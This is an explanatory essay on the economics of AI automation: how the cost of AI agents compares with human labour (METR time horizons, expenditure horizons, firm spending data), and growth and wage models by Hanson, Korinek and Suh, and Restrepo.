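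History offers less support than it might seem to for the thesis about the limiting input. Coal relieved a shortage of land and automatic switching relieved a shortage of operators, but in neither case did something other than human work then become the main limit on the whole economy. This is hardly evidence against the thesis, because none of these machines could do most of the thinking. People still had to drive the tractor, write the program and plan the telephone network, so human labour stayed scarce and those who lost one job could often find another. Hanson's explanation of rising wages predicts the same outcome as long as machines do only a few kinds of work.

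The speed of past changes may also be a poor guide to the next one, because AT&T spent much of its delay working out how to run a telephone company without operators, which was itself cognitive labour. Machines that could do this planning cheaply might shorten the next delay considerably, but a company would still have to install the equipment and persuade its customers to use it.

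## What AI work costs today compared with human work

By 2026, AI agents could do many software tasks that take a person an hour or two, for a few per cent of what the person would cost. An agent is an AI model that works through a task by itself, running programs and using other software. How far this holds for longer projects or for work outside software is much less certain.

Much of the evidence comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives each model a 50 per cent time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half the tasks that METR estimates would take a human expert two hours. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons for other kinds of work to vary by orders of magnitude.

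### Whether longer tasks cost more per hour

A long horizon is of little use to a buyer if it is too expensive to reach. In a December 2025 post, *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the expense from a METR chart. He divided the model's cost for a task by the hours a person would need for it, which gives an hourly cost to compare with a wage. METR's human software engineers cost about $120 an hour.

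| Model | Hourly cost on shorter tasks | Hourly cost near the model's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
| GPT-5 | $13 | $120 |
| o3 | $40 | $350 |

Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour, even on the tasks they did most cheaply. Ord concluded that part of the growth in horizons came from heavier spending on computing, and that practical use would fall further behind the headline trend.

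Agents may cost more on long tasks because they reread all the earlier text before each new step. If every step adds the same amount of text, a task with twice as many steps takes about four times as much reading. AI developers charge for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Smith (2026), in *DigDig*, describes a study in which coding agents used about 1,000 times as many tokens as ordinary chat about code.

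A 2026 analysis of METR's data priced individual runs and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. When a model succeeded at a task close to its 50 per cent horizon (the length of task it can complete in half of its attempts), the run typically cost about 3 per cent of what a person would have cost. That percentage showed no upward trend from older models to newer ones. Even with spending capped at one thirty-second of the human cost, the horizon doubled about every three months.

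The results differ because Ord's chart shows spending limits, while the later analysis uses what each task actually cost. Under a spending limit, a run that is unfinished when the money runs out counts as a failure. Successes on very long tasks help raise a model's horizon, so the limit has to be high enough to pay for them too.

Suppose a model usually solves two-hour tasks for $2 and occasionally solves an eight-hour task for $20. With a spending limit of $5, it can no longer solve the eight-hour tasks, and its measured horizon might drop from two hours to one. It needs a limit of $20 to regain the two-hour horizon. Ord's method would divide $20 by two hours and give $10 an hour, although the two-hour tasks cost only $1 an hour. Something similar happened with GPT-5, which solved tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29 but needed a limit of more than $10 to reach a horizon in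 that range.

The 3 per cent figure is the better guide to the point where AI becomes cheaper than human work, because that point depends more on the cost of doing a task than on the spending limit. Ord warned against relying on the high cost figures for OpenAI's models, because METR seemed to have estimated their prices from those of o1, an older model.

But the 3 per cent covers only successful runs. At its 50 per cent horizon, a model fails on average once for every success. If failures cost the same as successes, the figure rises to 6 per cent. If each failed run continues until it has cost a quarter as much as the human, the figure is 28 per cent. Including failures raised the cost noticeably for some of OpenAI's reasoning models, though there was still no upward trend.

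Part of Ord's concern still holds. METR (2026), in a note on measuring ability, cites research finding that the cost of any given level of ability falls quickly, while the best available performance keeps getting more expensive. These falls can be large. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that customers paid about 40 per cent less per task with Claude Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5.

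### The budget at which a person becomes better value

A task in METR's time-horizon tests has a definite end, but many projects don't. A team can always spend more to make a program faster or a design better. For such work METR (2026) proposed the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which a person and an agent achieve the same improvement. With less money the agent gets further, and with more money the person does. If s_A(x) and s_H(x) are the results that the agent and the person reach by spending x dollars, the expenditure horizon is the largest x for which

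s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on fixed hardware. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

To estimate the cost of human work, METR asked two leading contestants about six of their records. Together, these had taken about 140 hours and made training 9.8 per cent faster. METR combined this with an AI model's estimates of the effort behind other records and settled on about 16 hours for each 1 per cent improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

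Six AI models then worked alone, starting from a record set in March 2026, each with up to $10,000 for computing and its own running costs. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements, so their expenditure horizons were $0. The other four had horizons of $600 to $3,300. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, made training about 1 and 1.5 per cent faster, about as much as one or two typical human contributions.

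These horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human cost:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $160 | $120 |
| $2,500 | $2,300 | $3,300 |
| $10,000 | $9,400 | $14,400 |

With the highest estimate, Opus 4.8 would have been better value than a person over its whole $10,000 budget. METR thinks $2,500 is probably too low because it leaves out background thinking. One contestant estimated his own background thinking at about 500 hours over 18 records, or 28 hours a record, which is more than the 24 hours METR counted for the average record in its interviews.

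Other parts of the test favoured the agents. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50 per cent of GPT-5.5's, because the rest came from changes that worked only in very specific conditions. He called the agents' changes "mostly fiddling with knobs", though he admired one of GPT-5.5's ideas.

Even if an agent beats a person on the first $1,000, running it again doesn't produce the same gain. METR's explanation is that agents can find only some kinds of improvement, so a second run yields little more. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, but most were different combinations of the same few settings.

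For the same reason, a buyer should usually stop well before the expenditure horizon. Suppose an agent achieves a 1 per cent improvement for $1,000 and only another third of a per cent for the next $2,300. Using the agent instead of people for the first 1 per cent saves the buyer $1,500, but continuing to the horizon would lose that saving. It is better to stop at $1,000 and pay people to do the rest.

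The test measured agents working alone, so it doesn't show how much they help people who work with them. It is also out of date. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that the test left out Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, and developers have released stronger models since, so current horizons are probably longer. An agent that beats people at every budget has no expenditure horizon.

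### Cheap or not at all

Tom Cunningham, who worked on METR's test, had already argued in *Expenditure on Agents* (2026) that for most tasks, an agent either costs less than a person or can't do the work at all.

If he is right, most tasks will cross when models become able to do them, and further price cuts will make little difference to the timing. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose an attempt costs 3 per cent of what a person would charge, the agent has a two-hour horizon, and its risk of failure is the same in every hour of work. It then succeeds at half of two-hour tasks, a quarter of four-hour tasks and a sixteenth of eight-hour tasks. The buyer has to pay for more and more failed attempts, so the cost of a success, as a share of the human price, is

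(run cost + checking cost) × 2^(L/h)

The table shows the longest task that the agent does more cheaply than a person. L is the task's length, h is the horizon, and both costs are shares of the human price.

| | Checking is free | Checking costs 10% of the human price |
|---|---|---|
| Two-hour horizon | 10.1 hours | 5.9 hours |
| Same horizon, run cost cut by 90% | 16.8 hours | 6.6 hours |
| Four-hour horizon, original run cost | 20.2 hours | 11.8 hours |

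Doubling the horizon helps more than cutting the price by 90%, and the price cut hardly helps when someone has to check the work. The calculation makes cheap machines look better than they are because it treats each attempt as independent of the last.

METR's speedrun results fit the pattern reasonably well. The weakest models achieved nothing with their budgets, while the better ones made most of their gains early. METR's note on measuring ability also cites a finding that newer models improve mainly in how many tasks they can do and how reliably they do them, rather than in how efficiently they do the same tasks.

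The exceptions are tasks where a computer can check answers at almost no cost, so spending more on attempts raises the success rate. AlphaCode, an early program-writing system, solved almost no problems in a benchmark on the first try, over 15 per cent with 1,000 tries per problem and over 30 per cent with a million. Cheaper computing could make AI less expensive than human work sooner for many tasks of this kind. Cunningham's strongest version of the claim, that agents cannot do some tasks at any price, is hard to test because more spending might bring success, and no one has tried spending without limit.

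He puts more weight on a weaker claim, that extra spending on agents loses its effect faster than extra spending on people. This has a consequence for anyone who tries to measure AI's importance by how much firms pay for it. Let V be the value of the work and E the spending on it. A firm that wants the largest V − E keeps spending until the last dollar adds exactly one dollar of value. At that point

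E / V = ε

where ε is the percentage by which value rises when spending rises by 1 per cent. If ε is 0.1 for agents and 0.5 for people, the firm gets $10 of value for each dollar it spends on agents and $2 for each dollar it spends on people. Small AI bills can therefore go with a large amount of useful work.

Jones and Tonetti's result assumes that the cost of machine work falls smoothly past the cost of human work. If agents mostly do a task either cheaply or not at all, that will rarely happen, and firms will get much of the benefit as soon as they switch.

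### Costs outside the measurements

The 3 per cent figure covers only the cost of running the model. On a two-hour task for which a person would charge $240, each attempt by the agent costs about $7. If someone spends half an hour checking each attempt at $120 an hour, and half the attempts fail, each accepted result costs $134. That is 56 per cent of the human price, and it would still be 50 per cent if the model were free.

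Agents also do worse on ordinary office work than one would expect from their test scores. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes how a researcher tried in February to hand over three tasks from their job, soon after models had matched experts on GDPval. One agent built a working web page for an economic model, but the predictions on it were wrong. Another drafted an article, and after about forty comments from the researcher it was still easier to start again. A third made up the footnotes when copying a finished article from one website to another.

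Better models have replaced all three, so the failures may be out of date, but the uneven ability behind them may last longer. Epoch AI cites METR's finding that time horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's headline figures. On that basis, an agent that could handle five hours of programming could handle only three to seven minutes of clicking through websites. A firm that wants to automate a whole job has to deal with both kinds of task.

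Developers might also be selling AI work for less than it costs them, in which case some crossings could reverse when prices rise. Anthropic's accounts suggest that any such underpricing is small for now. The investment research firm Sacra reports that Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Prices a little over 3 per cent higher would have covered the loss if customers had bought as much. Even if prices tripled, a task that AI does for 3 per cent of the human price would cost 9 per cent of it.

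The larger risk is the computing that Anthropic has committed to buy but has not yet been billed for. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts these commitments at roughly $800 billion, and the company will need far more revenue to pay for them.

### Paid work that AI already does

Spending records show more directly what firms have replaced. Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, used payment data from Ramp, a company that manages business expenses. More than half of the firms that hired freelancers through online marketplaces such as Upwork in the second quarter of 2022, before ChatGPT appeared later that year, had stopped spending on these marketplaces by the second quarter of 2025.

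Stevens then compared firms by how heavily they had relied on freelancers. Among the heaviest users, each dollar less spent on freelancers was associated with only 3 cents more spent on AI from OpenAI or Anthropic. Among the next-heaviest users, it was 30 cents. He thinks the true figure is probably between the two.

The 3 cents does not support the 3 per cent from METR's data. Stevens could not see what firms paid their own staff to set up and run the AI, or whether anyone still did the freelancers' work. Firms that happened to be spending unusually heavily on freelancers in early 2022 would probably have cut back anyway. The paper also describes a saving of "20 to 25x", which is hard to reconcile with 3 cents on the dollar, a saving of about 33 times. The study is good evidence that firms moved money from freelancers to AI, but weaker evidence of how much cheaper the same work became.

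Across all the firms, the share of spending that went to freelance marketplaces fell from 0.66 to 0.14 per cent between late 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, while AI's share rose from zero to 2.85 per cent. AI's share rose by more than five times as much as the freelance share fell, so most of the AI spending must have paid for something other than replacing freelance work.

AI has taken over most visibly in programming. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to list the company's shares, reports that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of its code in September and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Montoro (2026) points out in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* that the company does not define what counts as a contribution. According to The Decoder, Anthropic had put the increase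 at eight times in the second quarter. A jump from eight to 45 in one quarter could mean that engineers began to use Claude very differently, or that the company changed how it counts.

In either case, engineers have not become 45 times as productive. METR cites a self-reported productivity gain of about four times for an earlier Anthropic model that had increased the amount of code eightfold, and it advises caution even about the fourfold figure. When code is cheap to produce, people tend to write more of it, including code that would not have been worth a programmer's time before.

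ABC Color's *Claude ya realiza el 26 % del trabajo para crear nuevos modelos* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude was doing 26 per cent of the work of developing the company's new models, up from almost none in February. This estimate covers research as a whole, and writing code is only one part of research, so it is plausible that the figure is much lower than 90 per cent. However, the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

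Spending on AI is still low outside programming. Rijo reports that large companies spend an average of under $75 a month on Claude for each person who uses it for work other than coding. At $60 an hour, that would buy 75 minutes of a person's time. By Cunningham's argument, the low spending doesn't prove that the AI does little work, but light use would explain it equally well.

Programmers who use AI also still put in a lot of their own time. Anthropic states, in a study of about 235,000 users of its programming agent, Claude Code, that they spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. If they spend much of that time giving instructions and reading the results, human attention remains a large part of the cost of code that Claude writes.

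## Hanson's growth model of machine intelligence

Comparing the cost of machine and human work can show which tasks machines will take over, but economists need a model of the whole economy to work out what then happens to output and wages. Robin Hanson built an early one in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* by changing the standard growth model as little as he could.

### The inputs

Y = A L^α K^β M^γ, where L = H + U

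Y is output and A is the general level of technology. L is labour, made up of human labour (H) and the labour of machines intelligent enough to replace people (U). M is ordinary computers, which help workers rather than replace them. K is all other capital, such as factories and roads. K also includes education, so L covers only people's basic capacity to work.

Each exponent is approximately the percentage by which output rises when that input alone rises by 1 per cent. Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. They sum to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only about 70 per cent. In a simplified version of the model, Trammell and Korinek attribute the shortfall to land, whose supply is fixed.

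The plus sign in L = H + U means that machine workers are perfect substitutes for people. In the formula for Y, by contrast, labour, capital and ordinary computers each make the others more valuable.

### When machine workers start to pay

Someone who buys a machine worker gives up the interest on the money and also loses value as newer machines get cheaper. The machine is worth buying only if it earns at least

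rent = (I + d) × P

a year, where I is the interest rate, P is the machine's price and d is the rate at which that price falls. Hanson assumes that computer prices halve every two years, which makes d about 35 per cent.

Suppose a machine that can replace one worker costs $1 million, the interest rate is 5 per cent and the worker earns $50,000 a year. Because buyers expect the machine's price to fall rapidly, it has to earn about $397,000 a year to break even, so nobody buys one and U stays at zero. If buyers expected the price to stay at $1 million, the machine would have to earn only $50,000 a year, which it already could. Rapid progress therefore gives buyers a reason to wait.

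Meanwhile, wages rise with output per person and the rent falls with computer prices. At Hanson's rates, the two become equal after about five and a half years in this example. Trammell and Korinek point out that rising wages would eventually make the machine worth buying even if its price never changed.

Once machine workers become profitable, wages can't rise above the cost of renting one, because firms would build more machines instead of hiring people. Wages then fall as fast as computer prices. Faster growth would probably raise interest rates, which would raise the rent, but a single increase can't offset computer prices that keep halving.

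### Growth before and after

The growth rate of output is the growth rate of A plus the growth rate of each input multiplied by its exponent. If interest rates are steady, ordinary capital grows as fast as output. Computers grow faster than output by d, because people spend a constant share of output on them and each dollar buys more every year. Before the crossing, labour grows only as fast as the human population, at rate n. Writing g for the growth of output and g_A for that of technology, we get

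g = (g_A + αn + γd) / (1 − β − γ)

After the crossing, labour grows like computers do:

g = (g_A + (α + γ)d) / (1 − β − γ − α)

Hanson uses 1.5 per cent for population growth and 1 per cent for general technology. The last column of the table shows a variant in which people keep some jobs permanently, with an exponent of 0.05.

| | Before | After | After, with some human-only jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
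| General technology | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Human population | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Cheaper computers | 0.7 | 9.4 | 7.6 |
| Sum | 2.1 | 10.4 | 8.7 |
| Divided by | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Growth rate per year | 4.3% | 45% | 31% |
| Output doubles in | 16 years | 18 months | 27 months |

These are instantaneous rates, like continuously compounded interest, so a rate of 45 per cent makes the economy about 57 per cent larger after a year.

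Growth is ten times faster after the crossing for two reasons. The sum in the fourth row is five times larger, because a quarter of production now depends on computers that get 35 per cent cheaper each year instead of a population that grows by 1.5 per cent. The divisor is about half as large, because firms can now turn extra output into extra workers, who produce more output. Only the fixed part of production limits this process.

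The speed of growth depends heavily on the size of that fixed part. When Hanson raises all three exponents by a fifth, and lowers technology growth to keep the starting rate about the same, the fixed part shrinks from 0.23 to under 0.08, and output then doubles in less than six months.

### Wages and income per person

The table below shows the basic model from the day of the crossing, assuming no human-only jobs and a constant interest rate. Wages and output per person both start at 100.

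| Years after the crossing | Wage | Output per person | Human wages as a share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 25% |
| 2 | 50 | 239 | 5% |
| 4 | 25 | 570 | 1% |
| 10 | 3 | 7,770 | 0.01% |

The total number of workers, human and machine, doubles about every ten months, so output per worker falls along with the wage. Wages could drop below what a human needs to live on if machines cost less than that to run.

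People's incomes can still rise, because most income now goes to owners. Hanson assumes that people as a group keep a constant fraction of the economy's capital, including the machine workers. Someone whose investments brought in about a sixth as much as their wage on the day of the crossing would have the same total income four years later, and far more after that. By then, someone with no investments would have lost three-quarters of their income. Econlib's *What the Future Holds* reports a conversation in which Hanson and the economist Bryan Caplan agreed that people would live well above subsistence by owning land, capital and robots, while the robots earned only enough to cover their own upkeep.

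In *Roberts On Robots*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson compares machines to trillions of immigrants waiting offshore, willing to work for a dollar an hour. He argues that letting in as many as wanted to come would push wages down to a dollar. The economist Russ Roberts replied that wages would instead rise for people whose work complements the newcomers' work.

Hanson's variant with human-only jobs allows for Roberts's point. Some customers may want a person to serve them, for instance for the status. If such jobs keep an exponent of 0.05, people's wages come to 5 per cent of output, which soon becomes a lot of money in a fast-growing economy. But Hanson compares only the steady states before and after. In between, people who had lost other jobs would crowd into the human-only ones. If they can move freely and interest rates don't change, his numbers imply that wages halve over about two years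 and take about two and a half more to recover. After that they keep rising by about 30 per cent a year.

Trammell and Korinek show that the fall in wages depends on two other features of the model. The first is that machine workers keep getting cheaper. If technology improves other equipment but not robots, wages stagnate instead of falling. The second is that production uses a fixed input besides capital and labour. If capital and labour were the only inputs, and doubling both doubled output, more capital could not lower wages even if machines were perfect substitutes for people. Better robots still could, if owners moved equipment away from human workers to build them.

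### Machines taking over one job at a time

In the basic model, machines become able to replace people in every job at once. Hanson's second version has a moving border between machine and human work, as the task models do. Hanson numbers the jobs from 0 to 1 in order of people's increasing advantage over machines, so that a person does a(θ) times as much of job θ as a machine does. Machines do the jobs below the border b, and people do the rest.

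There are two ways to write the wage. As long as people spread evenly over the jobs they still have, it is

wage = ρ(1 − b) × Y/H

where ρ is the exponent for all jobs together. In the border job, people and machines must cost the same for the same amount of work, so it is also true that

wage = a(b) × rent

The first equation explains why wages can rise for a long time. When machines go from 5 to 10 per cent of the jobs, wages fall by about 5 per cent relative to output per person, and two years of ordinary growth make up for that. When machines go from 90 to 95 per cent, they take the same number of jobs, but this is half of what people had left, so wages halve relative to output per person.

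The second equation shows what happens to wages in the long run. As the border moves up, people are left with jobs at which they have a larger advantage, and for a while this can make up for the falling rent. If their advantage is limited even in their best jobs, a(b) eventually stops rising and wages fall with computer prices. Without such a limit, wages might rise forever.

Hanson uses this version to estimate how fast machines could go from 25 to 75 per cent of job types. He assumes that people's advantage is three times as large at the upper border as at the lower one. Setting the two equations equal shows that a(b)/(1 − b) has to rise as fast as output per person divided by the rent. The advantage triples and the share of jobs left to people shrinks to a third, so the ratio has to rise ninefold. In four years, computer prices fall to a quarter, which accounts for a factor of four. Growth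 in output per person of 22 per cent a year accounts for most of the remaining factor of 2.25.

A lower growth rate wouldn't affect the timing much. If output per person grew by only 2 per cent a year, the change would take about six years. The size of people's advantage matters more. If it were thirty times as large at the upper border, the change would take about twelve years at the same 2 per cent growth.

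Which growth rate is right matters more to workers. In Hanson's four-year case, wages fall by about a quarter while output per person more than doubles. In the six-year case, wages fall by more than 60 per cent.

Hanson later looked for signs that such a change had begun. In *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, Scholl and Hanson (2019) studied 1,505 expert reports on automation in 832 American job types between 1999 and 2019. They found no change in the kinds of job that firms were more likely to automate, according to Overcoming Bias' *No Recent Automation Revolution*. This fits the long early phase of the model, but the data end before language models came into wide use.

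### How much depends on the assumptions

Hanson assumes that firms can build any number of machine workers instantly, but the supply of AI chips has recently fallen short of demand. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of renting Nvidia's H100 chip on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, although newer and better chips were already on sale. By March, buyers had booked all the capacity due to open before about September. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that a different index put the rental price at $2.74 an hour in October 2026. A shortage keeps the rent on a machine above the level in Hanson's formula, which delays the crossing, slows growth and holds human wages up for longer.

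The workforce in Hanson's model doubles about every ten months, which is more plausible than it sounds. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that the computing capacity of Nvidia's chips has grown at that rate for six years. That pace would be harder to sustain on a larger scale. Spending on information-processing equipment is less than 2 per cent of American output, whereas in the model a quarter of output goes to workers, nearly all of them machines.

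Unlimited supply also requires machines that can build more machines without much human help. Trammell and Korinek describe a model by Mookherjee and Ray in which robot factories need labour too. Without new technology, output keeps growing only if a unit of robot labour in those factories, given plenty of capital, can produce more than one unit of robot labour. Otherwise robots can't be made without people, who remain the limiting input, and output levels off.

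Hanson also fixes the rate of technological progress in advance. The speed-up depends almost entirely on computer prices continuing to fall after the crossing:

| Computer prices halve every | Growth after the crossing |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 45% |
| 4 years | 25% |
| 10 years | 12% |
| never | 4.3% |

If prices stopped falling on the day of the crossing, the economy would grow no faster than before, even though machines could do every job. So far Hanson's assumption has held up well for AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the performance a dollar buys has risen by about 49 per cent a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. At that rate, growth after the crossing would be about 51 per cent. However, the improvement came in spurts, and Epoch AI measures chips' theoretical performance. P in the model must include everything an owner pays for a unit of work, so if each machine worker needs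 some human checking, P will fall more slowly than chip prices.

Progress might also speed up as the economy grows, since more people and machines would be working on it. Hanson (1998) explained on a mailing list that he had fixed the rate of progress so that nobody could say he had "cooked" the result. In a variant where technology improves with production experience, growth can accelerate without limit. The fixed rate is cautious if progress responds to growth, but optimistic if computer prices stop falling so quickly.

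Hanson acknowledges that his model leaves out new kinds of job. New jobs at which people had a large advantage would work like the human-only jobs, supporting wages and slowing growth somewhat. They would also delay the crossing, and Trammell and Korinek warn that anyone who measures how quickly machines take over today's tasks may underestimate how much work is left to automate. But they add that people have a finite set of abilities. Once machines can match all of those abilities at lower cost, they can do the new jobs as well.

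Hanson's most important assumption is probably the Cobb-Douglas form, in which inputs are raised to fixed exponents and multiplied together. Hanson calls the different jobs strong complements, but their elasticity of substitution is exactly 1, so each job's share of income stays the same however cheap the others become. Output can therefore grow by 31 per cent a year in the variant with human-only jobs, even though the number of people who can do those jobs grows by only 1.5 per cent. With an elasticity below 1, the human-only jobs would limit total output, so growth would be slower and wages higher. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* predicts that such "weak links" will slow the acceleration.

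## Whether the change is sudden or gradual

In Hanson's basic model, computer prices fall steadily, but wages and the growth rate of output change abruptly when machines become cheaper than human labor. This happens because machines become able to replace people in every job at once, and because firms can build as many machines as they want.

### A threshold in the share of automated tasks

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) drop both assumptions. They define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can perform every task people can. They divide work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computation a machine needs for each. At any moment, machines can do every task that needs less than a certain amount of computation, and only people can do the rest. All tasks count equally in output, and they are complements.

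Let K be the amount of capital, L the amount of labour and Φ the share of tasks that machines can do. One unit of capital does as much of an automated task as one unit of labour. Suppose K is 10, L is 1 and Φ is 0.5. Each automated task then gets 20 units of capital, while each human task gets only 2 units of labour. The human tasks are therefore in short supply, and a unit of labour earns more than a unit of capital.

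More automation spreads the capital more thinly and crowds people into fewer tasks. The shortage disappears when both kinds of task get the same amount:

K/Φ = L/(1 − Φ), or equivalently Φ = (K/L)/(1 + K/L)

With ten times as much capital as labour, this happens when machines can do 10/11 (91 per cent) of the tasks. Beyond that point there are more people than the human-only tasks need, so some of them work alongside machines. One more worker is then worth as much as one more unit of capital, and both earn the same.

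The threshold does not depend on σ, because σ matters only when some tasks are scarcer than others, and at the threshold none are. But σ does affect what happens to wages on the way there. If A, the general level of technology, is 1, then

Y = [K^ρ Φ^(1/σ) + L^ρ (1 − Φ)^(1/σ)]^(1/ρ)

wage = [(1 − Φ) × Y/L]^(1/σ)

where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ. Korinek and Suh plot the case with K = 10, L = 1 and σ = 0.2. The table gives values from their formulas, with a last column for weaker complements.

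| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share | Wage if σ were 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | almost 100% | 3.3 |
| 70% | 4.5 | 4.5 | 99% | 4.7 |
| 83% | 8.6 | 6.7 | 78% | 3.0 |
| 87% | 10.4 | 4.4 | 43% | 2.0 |
| 91% (10/11) | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% | 1.0 |

Stronger complements (a lower σ) delay the fall in wages but make it steeper. With σ at 0.2, the wage peaks at about 6.8 when machines can do 82 per cent of tasks. It then falls by 85 per cent over the next nine percentage points of automation, while output rises by 35 per cent. With σ at 0.5, the wage peaks earlier and at a lower level, and the decline is spread over 21 percentage points of automation.

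By the 1 per cent test, labour stops being the limiting input when its share of income drops below half. With σ at 0.2, that happens when machines can do 86 per cent of tasks, even though the other 14 per cent still require people. Any worker can do those remaining tasks, so they don't keep labour scarce. When Korinek and Suh let workers differ in skill, a shrinking group of "superstars" can earn ever-higher wages while most workers' wages fall sharply.

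### The race between automation and investment

The table holds capital fixed, but owners would change how much they invest. A unit of capital earns almost nothing when machines can do half the tasks and earns 1 at the threshold, so owners would have a much stronger reason to invest as the economy approached it. More capital makes labour scarce again. If capital doubled just as the economy reached the threshold, the wage would rise from 1 to almost 11.

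The outcome depends on whether the capital stock grows faster than the range of tasks that machines can do. Suppose there are always harder tasks left to automate, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by a fixed percentage each year. Labour stays scarce only if capital grows at least as fast as that share shrinks. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, capital can grow by 18 per cent a year in the long run. If the human share of tasks shrinks by 1 per cent a year, wages rise by 2 per cent a year. Faster automation is better for workers up to a point. Wages rise by 18 per cent a year if the human share shrinks by 9 per cent, but by only 12 per cent if it shrinks by 12 per cent. If it shrinks by more than 18 per cent a year, wages collapse to what a unit of capital earns and stay there.

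The 18 per cent depends on their assumption that capital in a fully automated economy produces half its own value every year, before wear. If it produced three-tenths, the limit on capital growth would be 8 per cent, and much slower automation would be enough to cause a collapse.

The two abstracts of Korinek and Suh's paper state the condition for rising wages differently. In one, the condition is a thick enough tail of hard tasks. In the other, on NBER's site, it is slow enough automation. These amount to the same thing, because the yearly shrinkage of the human share equals the thinness of the tail multiplied by the speed at which machines improve.

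They simulate four scenarios. Each begins with machines able to do 61 per cent of tasks and with labour earning 66 per cent of income.

| Scenario | Tasks that only people can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year and never run out | Rise about as fast as output, which grows by 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | None after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do everything |
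| Aggressive AGI | None after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Most disappear quickly, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In the two AGI scenarios, wages end up about 64 per cent below their starting level, and output eventually grows by 18 per cent a year. In the aggressive scenario, wages reach their lowest level while about a sixth of tasks still require people.

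The bout of automation looks much like the aggressive scenario at first, so no one could tell during a collapse in wages whether it was permanent. The difference is that the bout leaves a tail of human tasks, which become scarce again once investment has caught up. These tasks need not be technically difficult, since a society could reserve some work, such as that of judges and priests, for people. But Korinek and Suh find that if production needs a fixed factor such as minerals, even an endless tail does not protect wages.

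The simulated collapses are probably too abrupt. In the main model, owners can move any capital to any newly automated task at once, even if that means turning a railway into a data centre. In an extension with specialised capital, compute earns very high returns until there is enough of it, which may take a long time. Existing statistics also can't be used to tell how far an economy is from the threshold. Korinek and Suh chose their starting values to reproduce the labour share, because nobody measures capital in units of workers or counts tasks as small as those in their model.

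Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, try to find out which side of such a peak today's economies are on. They prove that, with competitive markets and constant returns to scale, the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on capital per worker. They estimate that the labour share is still above that level in all twelve rich countries they studied, so more automation should raise average wages there. For the United States, a 1 per cent lower labour share is associated with wages about 2.4 per cent higher.

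This is weak evidence that the peak is far away. The data end between 2019 and 2021, before language models came into wide use. The estimate also depends on the units, because the formula's main term is the logarithm of capital per hour worked. That logarithm is positive when capital is measured in dollars but would be negative in thousands of dollars, which would probably reverse the result.

### Whether compute or algorithms hold automation back

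To automate a task, a firm needs an algorithm that can do it and enough cheap compute to run the algorithm. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out how the transition unfolds when only one of these is missing.

If the algorithms exist but compute is scarce, firms automate each task when compute becomes cheap enough. Workers leave that task gradually, and their wages change continuously, with some temporary declines. Total wages rise throughout.

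If compute is plentiful but the algorithm is missing, firms automate the task as soon as the algorithm arrives. Employment in that task drops at once, and the wages of workers with the relevant skill can jump up or down. When the algorithm automates the last task those workers could turn to, their wage always falls, because they lose the premium they earned for doing something no machine could.

Suppose a translator earns $40 an hour. If an algorithm can already translate but needs $200 of compute to do an hour's work, the translator's job is safe for now. As compute gets cheaper, that cost eventually falls to $40, and after that the wage falls with it. If the algorithm instead arrives after the compute needed for an hour's work has fallen to $2, the wage drops from $40 to $2 in a single step.

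Cunningham finds that agents mostly do a task cheaply or not at all, which suggests that the main obstacle is algorithms rather than compute. If compute were the main obstacle, there would be many tasks that agents could do only for more than a person charges, and he finds relatively few. The recent shortage of AI chips doesn't weaken this conclusion much. If running an agent costs 3 per cent of what a person charges, and checking its work is free, the price of compute would have to rise more than thirtyfold to make the person cheaper.

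The distinction is less clear in practice because developers need compute to train and test new models. A shortage of compute can delay a new algorithm, but the eventual switch may still be abrupt. Restrepo also assumes that firms adopt an algorithm immediately. Adoption delays like AT&T's would spread job losses over many years, even if the algorithm arrived suddenly.

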